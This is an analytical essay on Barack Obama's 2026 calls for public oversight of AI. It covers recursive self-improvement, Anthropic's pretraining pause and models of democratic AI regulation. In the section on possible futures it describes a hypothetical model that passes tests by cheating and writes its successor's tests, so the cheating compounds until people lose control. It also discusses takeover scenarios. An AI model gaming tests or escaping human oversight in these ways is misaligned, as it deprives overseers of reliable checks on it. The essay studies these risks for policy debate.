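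Much of what Obama asks for belongs in this third group. His concerns about work and about who benefits from AI would remain even if every model were aligned and no criminal could use one. In his remarks for the Obama Foundation, he said AI is expensive to develop and private companies control it, and he wanted regulation to steer it so that it "doesn't just benefit a few wealthy corporations". His worry about children falls into all three groups, since a stranger might use AI to deceive a child, a chatbot might give advice its maker never intended, or a company might deliberately design a chatbot that children find hard to stop using.

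### Is loss of control a special danger?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that public debate gives catastrophic misalignment too much weight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but took decades to spread because organisations had to adapt. They regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative. Many such scenarios assume that people will give great power to a system that has never proved reliable in less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to extend trust gradually, and point to established controls such as monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs.

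They argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider has much better evidence, because it can see the link in the message and the thousands of people who received it. They therefore favour stronger defences throughout society over restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They think it matters less which of the two risks an attack belongs to, since a good defence, like the supplier's changed password, often stops both.

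In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) focuses on the version of the alignment problem he considers "highest stakes", which concerns AI systems capable enough to take control from people. Engineers normally make things reliable by letting them fail in tests and correcting the fault. But developers cannot safely test what an AI system would do if it had a real chance of seizing power. They have to infer this from safe tests, and they might have no opportunity to correct a mistake.

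If Carlsmith is right, extending trust step by step offers less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. A safe system would do well in smaller jobs, but so might an unsafe one that had not yet had the chance to do harm. This is also the best reason to treat loss of control as a special danger. A criminal with a powerful model can do terrible harm, but the police can arrest them and other people can use their own models to resist.

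The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a normal industry. But the reports that agents had hacked real companies suggest that businesses do not always wait for proof of reliability before giving agents access to important systems. Neither settles whether Carlsmith's scenario is likely, because that scenario concerns far more powerful systems.

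The two sides could agree on many precautions, such as narrow permissions for agents and faster repair of insecure software. They differ more over slowing development. The case for a slowdown is strongest if a failure could be impossible both to test for and to reverse. It is weaker if faults appear gradually and engineers can fix them as they do, although a slower pace would also give defenders more time to prepare for misuse. In the opening that Gil reproduces, the reason Obama gave for welcoming the slowdown was "the stakes", which could refer to either danger.

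## AI that helps to build better AI, and why its speed matters

In his X thread of 14 September, Obama wrote that AI was moving "even faster than those who are engineering it can keep up with". In the passages that newspapers quoted and the published remarks from the fundraiser, he gave no reason for the speed and did not mention AI that improves itself or helps to build its successors. The Obama Foundation, summarising his conversations with young leaders, wrote that he expected AI to transform fields such as medicine and energy "often invisibly at first, then rapidly", but this prediction is about how AI spreads through the economy.

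Obama has said directly that AI is outrunning its engineers. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that he was thinking of recursive improvement. Two days before his thread, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. Obama had spoken with Amodei, and his thread opened by welcoming the labs' agreement to slow down. But his words also fit a worry he had voiced on *Decoder* in 2023, that developers do not fully understand what their models are doing. Engineers could fall behind for that reason even if people still wrote all the code.

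### How the loop works

Building a frontier model takes engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computers and supervise training, while researchers choose experiments and interpret the results. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how the company's Claude models had taken over parts of both jobs.

A lab might ask its current model to make a training program run faster. The model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The lab keeps the changes that work and uses them to train the next model. If that model is better at the same work, the next round of improvements takes less time or goes further.

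People still choose the goals, so the loop is not closed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) described recursive improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs that labs have given models for years, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other is "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

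### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast, and do not come from Obama. Suppose a lab needs 6 months to build each generation of models. It finishes three generations in 18 months and four in 24. If each generation instead helps build the next in 80% of the time, the first takes 6 months, the second 4.8, the third 3.84, and so on. The lab then finishes four generations within 18 months and seven within 24.

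| Generation | Months until finished, no speed-up | Each generation takes 80% as long | Only half of the work speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 17.7 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 30 | 20.2 | 25.1 |
| 6 | 36 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| 7 | 42 | 23.7 | 32.9 |

The speed-up is easy to miss at first, because the lab finishes two generations in the first year with or without it. Most of the difference appears in the second year.

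The 80% ratio cannot last forever. If it did, the times would add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, and a lab would finish an unlimited number of generations within that period.

The last column shows the effect of a bottleneck. AI cannot shorten half of the original six months, which goes to work such as a training run on a fixed number of chips. The other half shrinks by a fifth with each generation. The lab finishes three generations within 18 months and four within 24, the same as with no speed-up. The fourth arrives three months earlier than it otherwise would, but no generation can take less than three months. If bigger models also needed longer training runs, even this small gain could disappear. If training time grew by a fifth per generation while the rest shrank by a fifth, the third generation would arrive slightly later than with no speed-up.

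The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers could not review code fast enough once Claude was producing much more of it.

### How far the loop had gone by late 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

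Claude improved fastest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Real training runs will not speed up nearly as much, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is.

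In another test, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

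People still choose what to work on, so evidence about the models' judgement matters most. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. This comparison favours the models, since Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude was getting better at improving on researchers' poor decisions, but it was still far from replacing a good researcher.

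OpenAI reported similar progress in September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents were still logging less work than humans.

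*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as agents doing three days' work for every day worked by the human researchers. The figure measures how long the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) rejects the reading that Kahn's description suggests, that research has become three times as fast.

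The company's November figures were more useful because they measured success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A lab that relies on such agents will still have to wait for people to do the hard steps, much as in the last column of the table.

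These are the labs' figures about their own work, and both companies sell coding agents. But they published the weak results along with the strong ones, and outside measurements also show rapid progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people. The length of tasks that models complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. It has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before.

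### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three ways the trend could develop. In the first, it stalls. Good research judgement might not come from more data and computing power, or the world might run short of chips and electricity. They consider this unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. A stall would give governments the most time to prepare, although today's models would still change the economy as more organisations adopted them.

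In the second scenario, AI automates most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this scenario. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Governments could also use the same productivity for mass surveillance, and propagandists could tailor manipulation to each individual.

In the third future, full recursive improvement, models design and train their successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace. People move into checking and oversight. Favaro and Clark fear most that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming "more frequent but less understood" until people lose control.

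Suppose a model sometimes passes a test by cheating, and its developer lets it write the tests for its successor. If the new tests don't detect the same trick, training will reward it. The successor may then cheat more often, and it will write the tests for the next model. People may see nothing alarming in any single step, even though they understand less of the process each time.

Self-improvement could also make AI safer. Favaro and Clark allow that well-aligned models might discover better safety methods than people have, or might be wise enough to stop. They add that people may be unable to build the tools needed to determine whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous. OpenAI also admits that it does not know how to achieve full recursive improvement safely, according to Pogorelec.

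OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before release, which suggests that faults can be kept from compounding across generations as long as people check each one. But these checks take time. In the worked example, the lab builds its seventh generation in under seven weeks, and would be under pressure to test it just as quickly.

### Will it run away?

The idea of a runaway goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said in the institute's *Statement* (2026) that "we are approaching a runaway to superintelligence". Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).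 His forecast is narrower than Aguirre's warning, because a model could train its successor without making progress explosive.

Sceptics used to argue that the loop had not begun. *Are AI existential risks real*, published by the Brookings think tank in July 2025, found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary technician. The labs' 2026 results have made that claim out of date. Brookings also argued that exponential growth in a finite system cannot continue forever. That objection still stands, but it cannot be used to predict when growth will slow.

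The dispute is now largely about computing power. Labs can improve AI by buying more chips or by getting more out of the chips they have, through better algorithms, data and tools. An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, estimated that these software improvements had produced about half of recent progress. AI that fully automated AI research might speed them up dramatically, perhaps tenfold. Good ideas could become harder to find, each new model might need training from scratch, and experiments might need too much computing power, but the talk concluded that none of these obstacles was certain to prevent a dramatic acceleration.

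If cheap experiments on small models can reliably replace expensive full-sized ones, the lab in the worked example stays close to the 80% column for longer. Otherwise, it soon ends up in the last column. Published figures show that AI is speeding up parts of AI research, but they don't settle which case is right. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks. A runaway remains possible but unproven. Obama's statement that engineers can't keep up could be true without one, because people could also lose track of the technology in Favaro and Clark's second future.

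### The pace of lawmaking

Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold during one House's term. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold. In the worked example, the lab finishes four generations during the term without a speed-up and seven with one. A law that regulates what the first generation can do might therefore be out of date before the representatives who wrote it are next up for election.

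Politicians have known for years that AI moves faster than government. Biden's chief of staff, Zients, told Fortune (2023) that before the 2023 order Biden had said to his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Clark wanted lawmakers to learn about recursive improvement before they heard the term everywhere, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

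Part of Obama's timetable looks slow by this standard. He wants a plan from the 2028 presidential candidates, but the winner won't take office until January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher and just after the end of the period in Clark's forecast. His call for Washington to pass laws now better fits the speed he describes.

Lawmakers can partly avoid the problem by regulating the development process instead of particular abilities. For example, a rule requiring labs to wait three months before using a new model to build the next one does not go out of date when models learn a new skill.

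### The slowdown so far

Obama called the lab leaders' agreement a "good and necessary first step." Anthropic did not announce a specific delay until eleven weeks later, when Amodei disclosed in his November essay that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

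Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also test a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled these steps the day after the essay appeared. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The group also modelled the 14-day wait and the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

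| Measure | Median delay modelled |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027, for every model improvement | About 2 months for AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

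The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have. The January run should therefore start with better methods than a November run would have had. A waiting period directly affects the feedback loop, because it keeps the newest model from being used to build the next one. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a much longer pause.

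Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead while the delay hardly changes when *someone* builds a dangerous model. Favaro and Clark had already written in June that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy. It raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

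Some readers doubted that the pause was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, though the independent evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit might be able to. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues more broadly that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encourages others to race too.

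The estimated delay of 2 to 3 days also captures only part of the pause's effect. It covers when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but not how well Anthropic will have secured and aligned its models by then. If the reassigned staff fix a serious weakness, the six weeks will have been useful even if the estimate is exactly right.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time safety needs. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

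In the published excerpts, Obama does not say how long a slowdown should last, so his endorsement is compatible with either view. His description of the labs' agreement as a *first* step is reasonable. Lifland estimates that the long waiting period would do far more than anything Anthropic has done alone, and a company that adopted it voluntarily would risk falling behind any rival that did not.

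## Obama's case for public control of AI oversight

Obama argues for rules that bind all AI labs because AI will change the lives of people who have no say in how companies build it. Rivalry between labs is another, narrower reason to want such rules.

Obama was making this case before the alarm of September 2026. By August, the Obama Foundation had published an online account of his talks with young leaders. One of them, Oyungoo Enkhbold, who runs a free platform that teaches people in Mongolia and Central Asia about AI, asked how democratic leaders could benefit from AI while making sure that nobody turned it against their citizens. Obama told her that AI would be "a very disruptive technology", even more so than social media, and needed "some public regulatory structure".

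### The argument in five steps

Put together from those talks and the X thread, his argument runs like this:

1. AI will affect almost everyone, including people who never choose to use it.
2. A few private companies control it.
3. The standards that those companies set for themselves will not be enough.
4. People should have a say in decisions that change their lives, and in a democracy they get it through elected government.
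5. The public should therefore help to decide, through law, how companies develop AI and how people use it.

Obama states the second and third steps almost in these words. He doesn't state the fourth, but he relies on it when he writes on X that people can decide collectively "rather than sitting back and letting AI and its fallout happen to us" (quoted in Free Press Journal).

He supports the first step with the examples of coders in Silicon Valley who are losing work, radiologists whom AI may soon outperform, and a child in a remote village who might get a personal tutor. These are illustrations and forecasts, but other evidence supports the claim. The Associated Press reported that Americans of both parties were worried about rising electricity bills and the farmland and water that data centres take up. People who have never used a chatbot may still pay more for power because of AI. On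 jobs, the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* mentions a letter in which 200 economists and AI leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned of "large-scale job displacement". Heritage, a conservative think tank, opposes most new AI regulation, so it had no reason to exaggerate the letter's importance.

Obama asserts the third step without arguing for it, at least in the published excerpts. Trump's retreat from an executive order on AI in May 2026 would have helped Obama's case. *READ*, a press release from Senator Mark Kelly's office, relies on news reports to describe the abandoned order as a voluntary process for federal agencies to evaluate some frontier models. Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, blamed the retreat on pressure from powerful technology executives. He is a partisan critic, but Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to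 back off AI executive order* (2026) gave the same explanation. The companies won only a delay, since Trump signed an order with a voluntary scheme in June. Even so, oversight is weak if companies can delay it by calling the president.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under standards that no law required, so a company's own rules can do real good. The case is still compatible with Obama's claim that voluntary standards are not enough, because nothing would have obliged a competitor to shelve a model with the same faults.

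Heritage would resist the step from there to regulation. It argues that the "best regulation is often robust competition" among open and closed models and many providers. This is a fair answer to the second step, because more competitors would mean less power for each, but a poor answer to the third. A company loses business when its product disappoints its customers, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack are usually not customers of the company whose AI was used. Competition also means that a lab that spends an extra two months on safety risks falling behind.

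The fourth step is the moral claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which political philosophers call the all-affected principle. Most supporters of democracy accept some version of it, but it may commit Obama to more than he wants. Enkhbold cannot vote in American elections, though a model built in San Francisco could spread false stories in Mongolia. The principle would give Mongolians a say, which Congress cannot do because it represents only Americans.

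Obama partly addresses this difficulty. He told Enkhbold that regulation was needed in the United States "as a starting point, but also in other places", and on X he said he wanted Washington to take the lead on safety standards for the world. Enkhbold came away thinking that the gap in international guidance was urgent and that no government could fill it alone. But she asked for "shared standards and shared responsibility", and a standard that Washington writes and others adopt would provide only the shared standards. In the published excerpts, Obama does not say whether he wants a treaty, an agency or simply an American example for other countries to copy. Heritage reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had by then suggested a new international regulatory body, and it listed the idea among its reasons for concern.

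Even if all four steps hold, they support only the conclusion that companies should not decide alone. How much the public should decide, and whether it should do so through a regulator, remains open. Courts, for example, could make companies pay for the damage their models cause and let the companies work out their own precautions.

### Public money and private control

Obama gave the young leaders a historical reason for worrying about private control. He said AI is very expensive to develop, whereas "these kinds of big revolutions typically had government involvement" through subsidies that helped them get started. His example was the internet. The US Defense Department paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, from the 1960s.

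The contrast is fair for frontier models but less so for the research behind them. Obama's White House estimated that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Anthropic raised $81 billion, more than 70 times as much, in its stock market debut. The two sums were for different purposes and years, but they give an idea of who could afford to build a frontier model.

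The source of funding matters because funders can attach conditions. A government that finances a laboratory can ask to see the results and can stop paying. When private investors provide the money, the government has to pass a law to get the same access. This is probably why Obama went straight from discussing past subsidies to discussing a future regulatory structure, though he did not explain the connection.

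The internet is also an awkward example, because public funding gave the public little control over the social media companies that later grew up on it. This history supports Obama's conclusion better than it supports his contrast, because it suggests that even a technology with public origins needs rules once private companies run it.

Obama wanted those rules to prevent bad results such as misinformation and deepfakes, and to push companies towards "the things that we really need", such as faster cancer research and smarter energy grids. A regulator that can refuse permission can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can't make a company study cancer. For that, the government would need to offer grants or prizes, or place large orders itself, so Obama's second aim would bring back the public spending whose absence he had noted.

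### The lesson from social media

Obama compares AI with social media more often than with any other technology. In 2023 he feared that AI would work its way into children's lives as social media had. He told the young leaders that people already sensed AI might make "some of the problems with social media worse".

In a speech at Stanford University in April 2022, Obama argued that social media platforms should open their algorithms to regulators. A meatpacking company doesn't have to tell the public how it keeps its hot dogs fresh, he said, but it does have to tell the meat inspector. A year and a half later, on *Decoder*, he asked the frontier AI labs for much the same openness.

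The comparison with social media also explains Obama's impatience. Billions of people had joined social networks before most legislatures seriously considered regulating them. By then the companies were rich, and users had built friendships and businesses on the networks that strict rules might disrupt. A government that acts early on AI has fewer users to upset, but it also knows less about which harms will matter and may write rules for the wrong ones.

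### Three issues for the public

Obama presented his short list of topics for the young leaders (job displacement, safeguards for AI agents and watermarking) as a way to organise a public conversation across borders. He did not make a detailed proposal on any of them.

Safeguards for agents are mainly a defence against misalignment. A law could require companies to get a person's approval for certain agent actions, such as spending money or deleting files, and to keep a record of what the agent does. The issue is easy to explain because most people have used software that did something they didn't ask for.

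Watermarking is a defence against people who use AI to deceive. The developer hides a pattern in the pictures, sound or text that its model produces, and a detector can later find it. This works best when companies cooperate. A forger can use a downloadable model and switch the watermark off, and the missing mark may then make the forgery look more genuine. Jenny Romano, who asked Obama the question about responsible AI at a second meeting, takes a different approach. Her Portuguese company, The Newsroom, has built tools that help journalists trace where information came from, and she wants a system in which people can verify who said something and when. Such a system would certify real material, so it would not depend on forgers labelling their fakes.

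Job displacement belongs on the list for a different reason, since it can happen even when every system works as intended. The most obvious omission is biological weapons, which Obama put first in 2023. He may have left them out because the list is meant to rally the public and few people will ever encounter such weapons. The three issues are therefore a poor guide to which risks he considers gravest.

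### Educating people without talking down to them

Obama told the second group that educating the public about AI was "the most important thing we can do right now". He said people already suspected that AI would take their jobs and change how their children learn, but "nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way".

Romano also remembered the advice that making AI understandable was as important as any policy, and that campaigners lose "a lot of potential support" by sounding as if they are "talking down to people". She is now planning Locanda AI, a project in which anyone can join a discussion about what people want AI to do. It is named after the Italian inns where travellers and strangers shared a table.

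Obama wanted people to have the tools "to ask the right questions of the people in power and hold them accountable". This aim eases a tension in his advice, since a person who sets out to educate the public usually assumes that the public is the one that needs to learn. A parent doesn't need to know how a language model works to ask a company how long children spend talking to its chatbot. Trust is a harder problem, because AI companies know most about their products but have a stake in the answers, and politicians have elections to win. Obama called for a trustworthy conversation but didn't say who should run it.

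### What he asked of Democrats

On 10 September, Obama asked his party to take on AI oversight. He spoke at a fundraiser for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House (Pearce, 2026, *Debates over safety continue as artificial intelligence continues to expand*). He made his requests to Jeffries on the assumption that the party would win the House.

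Obama's central proposal was a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI. It would include plans for safety, children and jobs, as well as an answer for people who, as Raw Story quotes him, had been "rendered redundant". He also wanted a clear plan from the 2028 presidential candidates, and according to Pearce, he said AI would be one of his focuses if he were running.

Obama thinks AI is moving very fast, but he asks first for a "very public conversation", which is a realistic description of what a party that controls only the House can achieve. A House majority can pass a bill, but to become law the bill also needs the Senate and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Trump remains president until January 2029, and three days after the fundraiser he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". On its own, a House majority can choose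 the subject of hearings, summon witnesses and publish draft laws.

In the part of his 14 September X thread that Welborn excerpts, Obama went further, asking "our leaders in Washington", not just Democrats, for laws as well as a conversation. Two of his aims, safety and widely shared benefits, may conflict. Large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and testers needed to follow strict safety rules, so such rules might concentrate AI's profits in fewer companies unless Congress accounts for that risk when writing them.

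### Who would decide?

In his published remarks, Obama does not name the body that would make decisions about AI. He does not say whether it could only demand information or could also block a release or even stop a training run. Apart from voting and asking questions, he does not explain how citizens would take part.

One way to fill the gap is a regulator that answers to Congress, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company must apply for a licence to run a nuclear reactor, the commission's staff examine the design, and the commission can refuse. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Congress created the commission in 1974 because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought one agency should not do both. An AI regulator inside a government determined to beat China would face the same conflict.

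Congress can also change a regulator's course, and so can the president. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that safety rules would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. If a president could reshape an AI regulator in this way, its independence would depend on the president.

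Public hearings are quicker to arrange. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) is the official record of a subcommittee hearing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, held on 10 September 2025. A week later, Turner Lee (2025), who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, testified as an expert on regulation at a House subcommittee hearing on the future of AI. The committee normally picks the subject and invites the speakers, and citizens can watch. A hearing can embarrass a company and give lawmakers material for a bill, but it can't forbid anything by itself.

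A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people more of the work. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set one up with 99 members of the public, chosen to reflect the population and chaired by a judge. They spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about the country's constitutional ban on abortion, then recommended a much more liberal law than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters backed repealing the ban in a referendum.

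| | Regulator | Public hearings | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congressional hearings on AI, September 2025 | Ireland, 2016–18 |
| Who takes part | Appointed commissioners and expert staff | Elected members and invited witnesses | Citizens chosen to reflect the population |
| What it can forbid | A reactor without a licence | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
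| Main weakness | Companies and presidents may capture it | Members may perform for the cameras | Politicians may ignore it |

Locanda AI resembles an assembly but lets anyone join, so it would tend to attract people who already care about AI, whereas an assembly that chooses its members can also include people who don't. Some Americans have found a more direct way to take part. The Associated Press reported that many communities were trying to block data centres, and according to Heritage, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had imposed a moratorium on them. A town council can refuse a new data centre, but it has no say over what a company trains in its existing ones.

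These bodies could also work together. Amodei, for example, wants the law to require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to improve the next. An assembly could consider whether the extra time for safety is worth getting new medicines later, which is a question of values. Hearings could bring out what the delay would cost the labs. Congress could then pass the rule and leave a regulator to check that companies obey it. Obama has not proposed this combination, but his two statements fit it quite well, since he asked for a conversation in one and for laws in the other.

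### Does the public want the job?

The New York Times, as quoted by Raw Story, called anxiety about AI "a rare issue that many Republican and Democratic voters can agree on". In May, Fortune reported that much of Trump's MAGA movement favoured regulating AI.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or let AI develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9% chose faster development, and the rest were unsure.

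The question was a good one because it mentioned a drawback, and most people will say yes to safety if they think it has none. But slower development is an abstract drawback to someone who doesn't expect to lose anything by it, and the answers might change if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead. The survey is also older than the events of September 2026, which probably made people more worried. Most importantly, someone could choose the 80% option and still want experts to settle the details, so the result supports Obama's call for laws more than it supports the "very public conversation".

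### No plan, no expertise, no time

Obama asks Washington for "concrete proposals" but makes few himself. He holds no office, though, and a former president who published a finished bill would leave his party little to discuss. He was also more specific in 2023, when he wanted disclosure and independent checks, which would be a reasonable start to a plan. But he proposes little on the most difficult question, which is what the government may forbid. Two people who support "guardrails" could both quote him and still disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a company from training a model.

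Critics of public control also doubt that voters know enough, because few people can judge whether a test for deception is sound. But the public, through its representatives, can decide how much risk it will accept and for what benefit, and specialists can then determine whether a particular system meets that standard, as they do with nuclear reactors. Expertise doesn't settle how much risk to accept, since researchers who know the models equally well disagree about how fast to go. The public also has knowledge that the labs lack, such as teachers' knowledge of what happens to homework when every pupil has a chatbot.

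This division of labour works less well when specialists disagree about the size of the risk. If they can't agree whether the chance of losing control of AI is one in ten or one in a million, the regulator can't apply an assembly's limit of one in a thousand. Someone still has to decide how to act despite the disagreement, and there is a good democratic argument that whoever decides should be accountable to voters.

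The objection about time is harder to answer. About 18 months passed between the Irish assembly's first weekend on abortion and the referendum. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. Government can act faster. In June 2026, according to Heritage, the White House bypassed its own executive order and imposed export controls on America's leading AI model without a new law. But acting this fast is a problem for Obama's argument, because a few officials made the decision and left no time for a public conversation.

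Congress could reconcile public debate with fast action by debating the regulator's powers in advance. After hearings, it could decide when a regulator may halt a release, how long the halt may last and who can appeal. The regulator could then act within days. The slow debate would be about principles, which change less than the models do. This would not help with a danger that arrives before Congress has passed the law, which is the best argument for starting the conversation before the 2028 campaign.

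### Do Democrats argue too narrowly?

Sargent, writing in The New Republic, thinks most Democrats are broadly right about AI but make a case that is "way too narrow", and he wants them to make a more ambitious one. The environmental writer Bill McKibben made a similar appeal a day later in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (2026). He saw a chance for a politician to take a career-defining stand by connecting unease about AI with unease about a warming planet, and he thought Democrats could argue for preserving what is good about human intelligence.

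Sargent aimed this criticism at Democrats in general, and his headline presents Obama's warning as unnerving, not timid. But Obama's advice is somewhat narrow in the same way. He told Jeffries to prepare plans for safety, children and jobs, and two of those three are familiar subjects for any Democratic campaign.

Obama's approach of starting with what people already worry about makes sense if campaigners lose support by talking down to people. A voter whose daughter can't find a first job as a programmer can see why AI matters without a lecture about superintelligence. Larger claims are also riskier. A party that campaigns on warnings of an AI catastrophe may look foolish if the next two years are only disruptive, and may then find it harder to pass modest rules that would have helped.

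Watermarks and retraining are sensible responses to deepfakes and unemployment. Obama also supports slowing the development of frontier models, but those problems don't justify a slowdown. It would delay benefits he believes in, such as new medicines, and the argument for accepting that delay depends largely on the chance of a catastrophe. If he wants voters to accept a slowdown, he or his party will have to talk openly about that chance, including how uncertain it is.

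## How Obama's position compares with other politicians' views

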